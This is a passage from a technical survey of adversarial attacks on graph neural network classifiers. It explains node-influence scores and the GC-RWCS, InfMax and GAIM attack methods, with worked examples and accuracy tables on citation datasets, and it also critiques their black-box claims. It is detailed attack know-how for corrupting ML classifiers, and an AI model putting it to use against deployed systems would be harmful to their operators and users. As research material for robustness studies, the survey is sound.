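The effect of GradArgmax and GeneticAlg also shrank by about half a point to just over one point. Dai and colleagues put the overall gain at about one point, call it modest and recommend the method mainly because it takes little computation. They report one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the gain. Accuracy without an attack differed by up to 0.7 points between the two ways of training. On Cora, the accuracy of a GCN trained with edge dropping still fell from 81.7% to 72.8% when RL-S2V deleted a single edge near each target.

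## Ways to measure how influential a node is

The strongest attacks of Dai and colleagues need the model's gradients or many queries to find damaging edits. An attacker who alters whole nodes can rank them by influence using only the graph's edges, which show how far a node's features spread and how much they are diluted along the way.

### Degree, betweenness and PageRank

A centrality is a number used to rank nodes by their position in a graph. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) uses three common centralities as simple rules for choosing which nodes to attack.

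A node's degree is its number of edges. In a GNN, this is how many other nodes directly include it in their averages. Degree does not measure the node's share of each average or its effect on more distant nodes.

A high degree also tends to protect a node when it is the target. When Ngo and colleagues took degree into account in choosing targets, rather than choosing at random, the attacks' performance fell by 9.8% on average.

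Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

$$C_B(i) = \sum_{j<k;\; j,k \neq i} \frac{g_{jk}(i)}{g_{jk}}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between *j* and *k*, and $g_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through *i*. Nodes that link different parts of the graph score highly, even if they have few edges. In the six-node graph, A scores 7, D scores 6 and E scores 4. B, C and F score 0 because no shortest path between two other nodes passes through them.

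PageRank describes a walker who moves around the graph at random. With probability α, the walker moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with equal chances for each option. Otherwise, the walker jumps to a random node anywhere in the graph. The PageRank of a node is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-\alpha}{n} + \alpha \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{PR(j)}{d_j}$$

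As before, *n* is the number of nodes and $d_j$ counts node *j* as well as its neighbours. Ma, Deng and Mei set α to 0.85. A neighbour adds more to a node's score if the walker visits that neighbour often, and more if it has few other edges.

When edges have no direction, as in most of these experiments, PageRank stays close to degree. *Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (2024) proves that a node's PageRank, multiplied by the number of nodes, never exceeds its degree. But Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, proves that standard PageRank is exactly proportional to degree only if every node has the same degree.

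### Removing hubs from a network

The idea of attacking central nodes is older than GNNs. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of artificial network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges each. In one, all nodes had roughly the same degree. The other was scale-free, meaning most nodes had few edges and a small number of hubs had very many.

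Removing a random 5% of the nodes from the scale-free network left the average distance between nodes unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most edges doubled it. When the largest hubs were removed first, the scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing about 18% of its nodes, and a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes did so after losing only about 3%. The network with more evenly spread edges broke up at about 28%, whether the removals were random or not.

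These experiments measured distances and the size of the largest connected piece, which do not necessarily predict a classifier's errors. A two-layer GNN classifies a node using only nodes within two steps of it, so it can classify the node correctly even if no path connects it to most of the graph.

In the six-node graph, with the original features and two rounds of plain averaging, A, B and C are red and the others are blue. Removing D cuts the graph in two but doesn't change the class of any remaining node. Removing B leaves the other five nodes connected, but A's value rises from −0.63 to 0.39 and A turns blue. Although B has only one edge and a betweenness of zero, its feature of −9 helped keep A red.

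### From the loss gradient to a random walk

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) derives a score from how a GNN computes its predictions. It assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters or predictions and who adds the same small noise vector, ε, to the features of every attacked node. The score estimates how much altering node *i* would raise the model's total loss.

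For a small change, the rise in the loss is roughly the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's features, multiplied by the noise. By the chain rule, this is a sum over all nodes *j* whose predictions might change:

$$\Delta_i \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial H_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\, \varepsilon$$

Here $X_i$ holds the features of node *i*, $H_j$ holds the model's class scores for node *j*, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss at node *j*. The first factor measures how the loss at *j* changes with *j*'s class scores, and the second measures how those scores change with the features of *i*.

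A black-box attacker knows neither factor, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, had already linked the second to random walks. They considered a GCN that takes plain averages. A change at *i* reaches *j* along paths of *L* steps, where *L* is the number of layers and a step may stay at the same node. Each averaging step divides the change by the number of nodes in the average. A random walker who chooses equally among the same nodes has exactly these probabilities of taking each step. With *M* as the table of one-step probabilities, so that $M_{ji} = 1/d_j$ if *i* is *j* or one of its neighbours and 0 otherwise, the result is

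$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho \; W_L \cdots W_1 \; [M^L]_{ji}$$

The number $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk from the target node *j* is at node *i*, the source of the information, after *L* steps. The walk runs in the opposite direction to the information. The weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$ and the probability ρ that a path is active are the same for every pair of nodes. A path is active if no nonlinear step along it blocks the change by setting a value to zero.

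For example, a two-step walk from D can end at A in two ways. It can stay at D and then move to A, with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or move to A and then stay there, with probability 1/3 × 1/4. The total probability, 7/36 or about 0.19, is A's weight in D's representation after two layers.

Ma, Ding and Mei also assume that the first factor in the chain rule has the same average, *c*, at every node. Everything except the walk probability then forms a constant:

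$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] \approx C \sum_{j=1}^{n} [M^L]_{ji}, \qquad C = \rho\, c^{\top} W_L \cdots W_1\, \varepsilon$$

If *C* is positive, the attacker can rank the nodes without knowing its value. The remaining sum is over the entries in column *i* of the matrix $M^L$, so Ma, Ding and Mei call it the random-walk column sum (RWCS).

### The scores of the six nodes

The table gives the two-step walk probabilities for the six-node graph. Each row corresponds to the target node where a walk starts, and each column to the node where it ends, which the attacker might alter.

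| Target node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.396 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.083 | 0 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.194 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.306 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| E | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.278 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| **RWCS** | **1.45** | **0.77** | **0.77** | **1.09** | **1.11** | **0.81** |

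Every row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so the average score is always 1. A scores highest because it has a large weight in B and C, which have no other neighbours.

D and E both have two neighbours, but E scores slightly higher because its neighbour F has no other neighbours, while D's neighbour A has three in total. E therefore makes up 0.417 of F, while D makes up only 0.146 of A. With a single layer, D scores 0.92 and E scores 1.17, which is a wider gap. The second layer narrows it by letting D reach B and C through A.

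The scores include each node's effect on itself. Without that effect, D scores 0.78 and E scores 0.72, so D is the better choice for an attacker who wants to damage other nodes.

### What the derivation assumes

The random-walk result requires every path to be active with the same probability. Ma, Deng and Mei restate this condition as replacing each nonlinear step with an independent coin toss. In a trained network, whether a path is active depends on the features and the learned weights. If every path from A to D is inactive, a small change at A has no effect on D, whatever the walk probability.

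Xu and colleagues tested the result on Cora by comparing random walks with trained GCNs with two, four and six layers. The patterns of influence looked similar, but the comparison was visual, covered a few nodes and did not measure the error. They note that the colours can differ for nodes with very large degrees, because the trained networks used the standard GCN weights, which give such nodes less weight than plain averaging does. In the six-node graph, the standard weights would lower A's score from 1.45 to 1.19 without changing the ranking.

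The ranking can change if each node in a GNN sums its neighbours' values instead of averaging them. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) derives the gradient for such a network without nonlinear steps and shows that it depends on the number of walks between two nodes rather than the probability of those walks. The two-step walk counts are 11 for A, 10 for D, 8 for E, 6 each for B and C, and 5 for F. D is now clearly ahead of E because having many neighbours no longer dilutes D's effect on A.

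The label assumption is that every node has the same chance of belonging to each class and that the model confuses the classes at the same rates everywhere. In a real citation network, a paper's likely topic depends on its position in the network, and the model's mistakes may cluster where communities meet. Without this assumption, each target needs its own weight in the sum, and a black-box attacker does not know those weights.

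Even when the assumption holds, the constant *C* can be zero. Each entry of *c* is the share of nodes that the model assigns to a class minus the share that belong to it. If the model predicts every class as often as it occurs, these differences are all zero, and the formula predicts no average rise in the loss for any node. With the loss that Ma, Ding and Mei use, correctly classified nodes contribute nothing to the gradient, and the contributions of misclassified nodes then cancel out.

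The derivation also multiplies the averages of the two factors as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the same features. It is therefore better seen as a reason to try RWCS than as a guarantee that it works. When Ma, Ding and Mei chose nodes by RWCS in an experiment on Citeseer, a GCN's loss did rise almost linearly with the strength of the noise.

A higher loss does not always mean more errors, since a target changes class only if the attack overcomes the model's preference for the correct class. Ma, Deng and Mei separate these two matters. In their version, the model misclassifies node *j* when the attacked nodes' combined walk probability exceeds a threshold:

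$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j$$

Here *S* is the set of attacked nodes. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the lead of the correct class over its rival, divided by how strongly the noise favours the rival. RWCS estimates the left side but leaves out the threshold, so it weights influence on easily flipped nodes and on nodes that are almost impossible to flip equally.

### RWCS and PageRank

RWCS counts walks of one fixed length, while PageRank mixes walks of all lengths. Expanding Grolmusz's formula for PageRank, with the same one-step probabilities, gives

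$$n \cdot PR(i) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)\,\alpha^t \sum_{j=1}^{n} [M^t]_{ji}$$

The inner sum is the RWCS for walks of *t* steps, so PageRank is a weighted average of RWCS over all walk lengths. With α = 0.85, two-step walks get about 11% of the weight, and the average length is 5.7 steps. PageRank therefore gives most of its weight to walks longer than a two-layer GCN can use.

The two rankings still tend to agree, because a walk's position soon depends very little on where it started. As *L* grows, RWCS on a connected graph approaches a multiple of $d_i$. In the six-node graph, the limits are 1.5 for A, 1.125 for both D and E, and 0.75 for the rest, so the difference between D and E disappears in a very deep network. Xu and colleagues point out that this convergence is fast in a densely connected core and slow in tree-like parts of a graph, so the same number of layers can reach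 very different shares of the nodes.

An attacker may not know the number of layers. Ma, Ding and Mei used *L* = 4 against networks with two and seven layers, and reported that the choice made little difference. RWCS and PageRank also performed very similarly in their attacks.

*Multi-Label Node Classification with Label Influence Propagation* (2026) extends the link between influence and random walks to personalised PageRank, in which the walker's jumps always lead back to the starting node.

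### Graph scores, model scores and actual removal

Degree, betweenness, PageRank and RWCS can be computed from the edges alone. This makes them useful to a black-box attacker, but it also means a node has the same score whatever the model predicts. *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Twitter, where the accounts that most affect other users' politics may not be those that most affect their fashion.

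Scores based on a model's gradients account for the features and the learned weights but, like GradArgmax, rely on the effect of a very small change. Explanation methods also use the model, usually to find the nodes that most influenced a single prediction.

The direct way to measure the effect of removal is to delete the node and run the trained model again. Li and colleagues define a node's influence as the total change in the predicted probabilities of all other nodes:

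$$F(r) = \sum_{i \neq r} \big\lVert g(G)_i - g(G_{-r})_i \big\rVert_1$$

Here $g(G)_i$ is the vector of class probabilities for node *i*, and $G_{-r}$ is the graph without node *r*. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over the classes.

The next table compares the scores for the six-node graph. The last column gives the sum of the absolute changes in the other nodes' values, because this small model doesn't output probabilities.

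| Node | Neighbours | Betweenness | PageRank × 6 | RWCS, *L* = 2 | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 1.43 | 1.45 | 15.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2.82 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2.82 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 3.54 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

E has the second-highest RWCS, but removing B or C changes the other nodes' values about twice as much as removing E, because B and C have such large negative features. A large change does not necessarily cause errors. Removing A changes the other values by far the most, mainly because B and C fall from −2 to −9, but both were already red and no node changes class.

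Deleting every node in turn took Li and colleagues up to 41 hours on one dataset. Their approximation, NORA, combines gradients with a score based on degrees and takes less than a minute. For a GCN on Cora, NORA's correlation with the effect of actual removal was 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the gradient part alone and 0.87 for the degree part alone. A score based only on the graph can therefore predict the size of the effect quite well, although Li and colleagues tuned their settings on 10% of the true values.

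Neither part was reliable in every case. On a Twitter graph of 5,435 users, the correlation was 0.95 for the gradient part and 0.63 for the degree part. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, with a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it was only 0.15 for the gradient part and 0.91 for the degree part.

Li and colleagues keep the trained model fixed, as in an evasion attack. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) estimates how removals before training would change the learned weights, using influence functions to approximate the result of retraining. Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025) note in *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs* that even a node without a label can influence training, because its features and edges affect what the model learns from the labelled nodes around it.

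## Choosing a set of nodes to alter

An attacker who controls several accounts wants the combination that causes the most errors, which may not be the accounts with the highest individual scores. Two influential nodes can disturb the same neighbours, in which case attacking the second adds little. Ma, Ding and Mei encountered this problem when they used the random-walk column sum (RWCS) to choose nodes for an attack.

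### An attacker with a few ordinary accounts

Their example is a social network in which the attacker holds a few bot accounts and has little chance of taking over a celebrity's. The attacker therefore faces two limits on the set *S* of attacked nodes:

$$|S| \le r \quad \text{and} \quad d_i \le m \;\text{ for every node } i \text{ in } S$$

Here *r* is the number of nodes the attacker may alter, and *m* is the highest degree an attacked node may have. In the experiments, *r* is 1% of the graph's nodes, or 27 papers on Cora, 33 on Citeseer and 197 on Pubmed. The value of *m* is the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% of nodes, which excludes nearly all of those nodes from attack. A stricter version uses the best-connected 30% instead.

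In this untargeted evasion attack, the attacker sees the graph and the node features but not the model's parameters or predictions. This rules out methods such as RL-S2V, which learns from the model's predictions. The attacker uses only the graph to choose nodes, then adds the same noise vector, ε, to each chosen node's features.

### More loss without more errors

Ma, Ding and Mei attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasingly strong noise. When they chose the nodes by RWCS, the loss kept rising but accuracy soon stopped falling. The same thing happened when they altered more features per node instead of changing each feature more.

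A misclassified node counts as one error, however confident the model is in the wrong class. Its loss can still rise, so an attack that concentrates on a few targets can keep raising the loss without adding errors.

The six-node graph shows how this happens. Suppose a two-layer model misclassifies a target once the sum of the attacked nodes' influences on it exceeds 0.35. Each attacked node's influence on a target is the two-step walk probability from the previous section. The table gives the total influence on each target for three possible pairs of attacked nodes.

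| Target | A and D | A and E | A and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **Total score** | **2.54** | **2.56** | **2.26** |
| **Targets flipped** | **4** | **6** | **5** |

The pair A and D has nearly the same total score as the pair A and E, but altering A and D flips four nodes, while altering A and E flips all six. Altering A and D pushes A, B, C and D far past the threshold, which is more than they need to flip, but leaves E just short of it and has little effect on F. Altering A and F also works better than altering A and D, even though F's own score is well below D's.

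RWCS chooses A and E here only because E's score is 0.02 higher than D's. It does not account for the overlap. Betweenness would choose A and D.

If the degree limit excludes A, no pair flips more than three nodes. D and E, which have the highest remaining total (2.20), flip three, but B and C also flip three with a total of only 1.54.

Stronger noise lowers every threshold, so the best node to alter can change. At a threshold of 0.1, D alone flips all six nodes, while A flips only five despite its higher score, because A is three steps from F.

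At that threshold, E flips three nodes if the attacker alters it alone, but adds only one if A is already under attack. This is an example of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If *h*(*S*) is the misclassification rate when the attacker alters the set *S*, then *h* is submodular if

$$h(S \cup \{v\}) - h(S) \;\ge\; h(T \cup \{v\}) - h(T)$$

for every set *S* contained in a larger set *T* and every node *v* outside *T*. In words, a node adds at least as many errors to a small set as to a larger one that contains it.

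The misclassification rate does not always behave this way. At the original threshold of 0.35, attacking D alone flips no nodes, but attacking it along with A flips one more node than attacking A alone. Ma, Ding and Mei prove that the rate is approximately submodular if attacking more nodes never corrects an error and the noise is strong enough. The noise is strong enough if more than *r*/(*r* + 1) of the targets that a set of attacked nodes can flip would also flip if the attacker altered just one node from the set. With 27 attacked nodes, as on Cora, that is more than 96% of the targets, which is a demanding condition.

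### The greedy correction

Diminishing returns suggest choosing one node at a time and ignoring targets that earlier choices have probably flipped. Ma, Ding and Mei call their method greedily corrected RWCS (GC-RWCS). It works as follows:

1. For each target, list the *l* nodes with the highest *L*-step walk probabilities, leaving out any with a probability of zero.
2. Score every permitted node by the number of lists that contain it.
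3. Add the node with the highest score to the attacked set. Remove it, and all nodes within *k* steps of it, from the candidates.
4. Delete every list that contains the chosen node, on the assumption that the attack will flip those targets.
5. Return to step 2 until the set contains *r* nodes.

They set *L* to 4, *l* to 30 and *k* to 1 for every model and dataset. Removing the neighbours in step 3 also helps prevent overlap, since nearby nodes tend to affect the same targets.

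On the six-node graph with *L* = 2, *l* = 2, *k* = 1 and no degree limit, the lists are:

| Target | Nodes on its list |
|---|---|
| A | A, and either B or C (tied) |
| B | A, B |
| C | A, C |
| D | D, E |
| E | E, F |
| F | E, F |

A and E are each on three lists. If the attacker takes A first, the lists of A, B and C disappear, and B, C and D are no longer candidates. E is still on three lists and F on two, so the attacker takes E next. Starting with E leads to the same pair. D is on only one list, although its total score is almost the same as E's.

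The lists discard much of the information in the walk probabilities. The thirtieth node on a target's list counts as much as the first, even if its share of the target's representation is tiny. This simplification is reasonable only if the noise is strong enough to flip the target's predicted class through a node with a small share.

In the Citeseer experiment with increasing noise, GC-RWCS raised the loss the least of the strategies Ma, Ding and Mei compared, but it lowered accuracy the most once the noise was strong.

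### Losses on the citation networks

For the main experiments, Ma, Ding and Mei trained each model on 60% of the nodes, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the other 20%, then averaged the results over 40 random splits. They attacked a two-layer GCN and two seven-layer versions of the jumping knowledge network (JKNet), a design by Xu and colleagues that combines the outputs of all its layers before making a prediction. JKNetConcat joins these outputs end to end, while JKNetMaxpool keeps the largest value in each position.

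The table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker cannot alter the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. JKNetMaxpool had similar results to JKNetConcat.

| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
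| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

The largest loss was on Cora, where GC-RWCS cut JKNetConcat's accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%. The attack altered 27 papers and added about 180 errors among the roughly 540 test papers. Altering randomly chosen nodes lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, compared with 33.5 for GC-RWCS, so about half of the damage did not depend on choosing the nodes well. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, random choice did 38% to 61% as much damage as GC-RWCS.

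PageRank and RWCS did worse than random choice against JKNetConcat on Cora. In the stricter test, which excluded the 30% of nodes with the highest degree, PageRank left accuracy at 79.6%, while random choice lowered it to 70.7%. The degree limit is a likely cause, because among nodes of similar degree, both scores favour those whose neighbours have few other neighbours. Much of the influence then falls on a few targets whose predictions would have changed with less.

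The GCN was much harder to attack. On Cora, GC-RWCS lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 85.6% to 78.5%, and choosing the permitted nodes with the highest degree lowered it to 78.2%. On Pubmed, GC-RWCS led betweenness by about one point, but the difference was not statistically significant. GC-RWCS clearly beat every simpler rule only on Citeseer.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the GCN lost less accuracy. Depth may be part of the reason, since noise can travel seven steps in a seven-layer network but only two in a two-layer one, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ma, Deng and Mei later repeated the experiment with a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GC-RWCS cut its accuracy on Cora from 87.7% to 57.1%. Perhaps the noise makes a GAT give more weight to the altered nodes, which a GCN cannot do because its weights depend only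 on degrees.

Changing *L* made little difference. With any value from 3 to 7, GC-RWCS left JKNetConcat's accuracy on Cora between 52.1% and 54.3%.

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the experiments the work's main weakness and questioned whether an attacker could alter 1% of the nodes. In a social network with 100 million accounts, that would mean controlling a million of them.

### Where the noise came from

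Ma, Ding and Mei describe their setting as black-box. Their choice of nodes does use only the graph, but they constructed the noise from the gradients of the model under attack. For each feature *j*, they added up the gradients of the loss over all nodes:

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_{ij}}$$

The attack then changes only the 2% of features with the largest absolute values of $g_j$, which is 28 of the 1,433 on Cora. It adds λ to a feature if $g_j$ is positive and subtracts λ if it is negative. In the main experiments, λ was 1.

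Calculating these gradients requires the model's parameters, which a black-box attacker does not have. It also requires every node's true label, because the loss in the formula covers all nodes. The first NeurIPS reviewer concluded that the method was "not truly black-box".

Ma, Ding and Mei defend their use of gradients as a substitute for domain knowledge. A real attacker who understands the task would know which features matter and in which direction to change them. Someone attacking a model that predicts income, for example, would know that age is important. The features in the benchmark datasets have no such meaning, so the researchers used gradients instead. They also used the gradients only to pick a few features and their signs, and they added the same noise to every attacked node.

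This defence works for the comparison between strategies, because every strategy used the same noise. It is less convincing for the size of the losses, because real domain knowledge may be less accurate than an average of the model's gradients.

Ma, Ding and Mei also ran a small test without gradients. They generated two scale-free graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, and computed every node's label from a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The attacker knew a couple of the features with large weights, but nothing about the trained GCN. When the attacker could not alter the top 10% of nodes, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on the first graph and from 85.2% to 77.5% on the second. Choosing nodes at random lowered it to 79.3% and 82.4%. On the second graph, choosing nodes by degree worked about as well as GC-RWCS, lowering accuracy to 77.4%.

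The attack can therefore work without any access to the model. But knowing two important features out of ten is a large advantage, and the labels followed a simple neighbour sum, which suits this kind of attack.

In 2021, Ma, Deng and Mei acknowledged that the original set-up was "not completely black-box" and replaced the model's gradients with those of 20 proxy GCNs, trained separately on different data splits from the models under attack. They kept only features whose gradients had the same sign in at least 80% of the proxies, then took the top 2% by average gradient size. This attack doesn't need the model's parameters, but training the proxies still requires labels. By the usual definitions, the experiment is therefore a grey-box attack with surrogate models, unless one again accepts the proxies as a stand-in for domain knowledge.

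They also raised λ from 1 to 10, so the results of the two papers are not directly comparable. With the new, stronger noise, choosing nodes at random lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 77.6%. This was slightly more damage than GC-RWCS did in their rerun under the original conditions, where accuracy fell to 78.3%.

Neither version keeps the features within their normal range. If a feature is 1 when a paper contains a word and 0 when it does not, noise of strength 1 can produce 2 or −1, and noise of strength 10 can produce 11 or −10. No real paper has such values, so a simple check of the input would detect them.

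### Recasting the attack as influence maximisation

GC-RWCS corrects the score with rules of thumb. Ma, Deng and Mei instead look for the set of attacked nodes that maximises the number of misclassified nodes.

They use the threshold from the previous section: the model misclassifies target *j* once the influence reaching it exceeds the correct class's lead divided by how strongly the noise favours the rival. In full, with the nonlinear steps treated as random and the class scores averaged over them, the threshold is

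$$\theta_j = \frac{\bar H_{j y_j} - \bar H_{jk}}{(W_k - W_{y_j})^{\top} \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar H_{j y_j}$ is the average score of the correct class before the attack, and $\bar H_{jk}$ is the average score of the class *k* that the model prefers after it. The vectors $W_k$ and $W_{y_j}$, taken from the product of all the layers' weight matrices, give how strongly the features count towards each class. Doubling the noise halves the threshold.

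The threshold is infinite if no other class overtakes the correct one. This can easily happen when every attacked node receives the same noise. With two classes, for example, noise that favours "red" can flip blue nodes but never nodes correctly classified as red.

Choosing the attacked nodes is now a form of influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks in which the aim is to choose a few people to adopt a product or spread a message so that as many others as possible follow. In the linear threshold model, a person follows once the combined influence of those who have already adopted reaches their threshold. The attack is simpler in one respect because influence travels only from attacked nodes to targets, so a misclassified target does not go on to influence others.

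Finding the best set is still NP-hard, even if the attacker knows every threshold, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether *r* sets from a given collection can together contain every element. Each set becomes a node that the attacker may alter, and each element becomes a target. A node influences exactly the targets in its set and can flip any of them on its own. An attacker who could always find the best *r* nodes could therefore solve set cover. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 27 of Cora's papers.

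A black-box attacker does not know the thresholds either. Ma, Deng and Mei deal with both difficulties by treating each threshold as random. If $F_j$ is the probability that the threshold of target *j* lies below a given value, the expected number of misclassified nodes is

$$h(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji}\Big)$$

They prove that *h* is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave for positive values, meaning that it never becomes steeper as the influence grows. This requires that higher positive thresholds are never more likely than lower ones. The fixed threshold of 0.35 in the six-node example breaks this condition, which is why D could gain in value once A was under attack.

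For such a submodular function, an attacker can choose the nodes greedily, each time adding the node that raises *h* the most. This achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in *h*. The guarantee applies to the expected number of errors under the assumed thresholds, not the actual number for a particular model. The expected and actual numbers would be close on a large graph if the thresholds were independent, but Ma, Deng and Mei note that predictions for neighbouring nodes tend to be related.

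To see whether the condition is realistic, they trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times from different starting weights and calculated the thresholds of randomly selected nodes. They concluded from looking at the distributions that higher positive thresholds were indeed less common for most of these nodes.

### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

Each choice of distribution for the thresholds gives an attack. InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are spread evenly between −*b* and *a*, with negative values standing for nodes that the model already gets wrong. The expected number of errors is then

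$$h(S) = \frac{1}{a+b} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \min\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big) + b \Big)$$

Influence on a target counts only up to *a*. The value of *b* does not affect which nodes the attacker chooses.

With *a* = 0.35 in the six-node graph, the total capped influence is 1.90 for A with D, 2.06 for A with F and 2.10 for A with E. Ranking the pairs by the number of nodes they flip gives the same order. D alone has a slightly higher capped score than E alone, 1.09 against 1.01, but after the attacker has chosen A, D adds only 0.54 to the total and E adds 0.74.

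InfMax-Norm assumes that the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The benefit of extra influence then fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point.

The two earlier methods, RWCS and GC-RWCS, are closely related to InfMax-Unif. If *a* is very large, the cap never applies and InfMax-Unif becomes RWCS. Ma, Deng and Mei also show that GC-RWCS without the removal of neighbours is the same as InfMax-Unif with *a* = 1 and the lists in place of the walk probabilities.

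The experiments use 0.01 for both *a* and σ, so influence over about 1% of a target's representation is enough for full credit under InfMax-Unif. The next table gives accuracy in per cent with the proxy-based noise, λ = 10 and the top 10% of nodes excluded from selection.

| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
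| No attack | 85.5 | 87.7 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Random | 77.6 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 72.8 |
| Degree | 73.4 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 62.2 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 70.4 | 55.4 |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 53.7 |
| InfMax-Norm | 69.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 52.5 |

The new methods matched or slightly beat GC-RWCS in most cases. On Cora and Citeseer the improvement was at most 1.6 points, and on Pubmed it was nearly three. The largest difference came in the stricter version of the test, where InfMax-Norm lowered the GAT's accuracy on Pubmed to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for GC-RWCS. The theory's main advantage is that it replaces two rules of thumb with a single assumption about the thresholds, without making the attack less damaging.

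A cap of 0.01 suits strong noise. When Ma, Deng and Mei made the noise very weak, plain RWCS sometimes did better than the capped method against the GCN. Flipping a target with weak noise takes more influence, so a cap that low undervalues adding influence to the same target.

They also attacked a synthetic graph with four communities to see where the chosen nodes lay. GC-RWCS and the two InfMax methods spread their choices more evenly over the communities than the other methods did.

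### Choosing nodes and feature changes together

All of these methods add the same noise to every attacked node. The first NeurIPS reviewer had already suggested that tailoring the changes to each node could do more damage. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that does this and chooses nodes by how much damage their best changes can do.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on the graph. The surrogate is a GCN without nonlinear steps, so its class scores are a linear function of the features. Suppose the attacker alters node *i* to make the model assign target *j* to class *c* instead of its current class $\hat c$. Each unit added to feature *q* changes the lead of *c* over $\hat c$ by

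$$\omega_q = \alpha_{ij}\,\big(w_{qc} - w_{q\hat c}\big)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of *i* in the representation of *j*, and $w_{qc}$ is the weight of the feature for class *c*. The attacker sets a feature to its maximum if $\omega_q$ is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, and keeps only the changes that contribute most. Yang and colleagues call this a linear programme, but each feature has its own separate limits, so a simple ranking solves it. Binary features stay at 0 or 1, which avoids the impossible values of the earlier attacks.

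A target can count towards a node's score if the best changes flip it in the surrogate. The score is the largest number of such targets that the node can flip to the same wrong class. Yang and colleagues require a single class because changes that push different targets towards different classes can cancel out. They then combine the changes that occur most often among the node's targets into one final set. Each target can count towards only one attacked node's score, which serves the same purpose as deleting lists in GC-RWCS.

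The scores count only targets that one node can flip by itself. In the six-node example with a threshold of 0.35, A and E together flip D, but neither can do so alone, so D would not count toward either node's score.

Yang and colleagues altered 2% of the features of each node in a set containing 1% of the nodes. They excluded the 10% of nodes with the highest degree from this set. All their models had two layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

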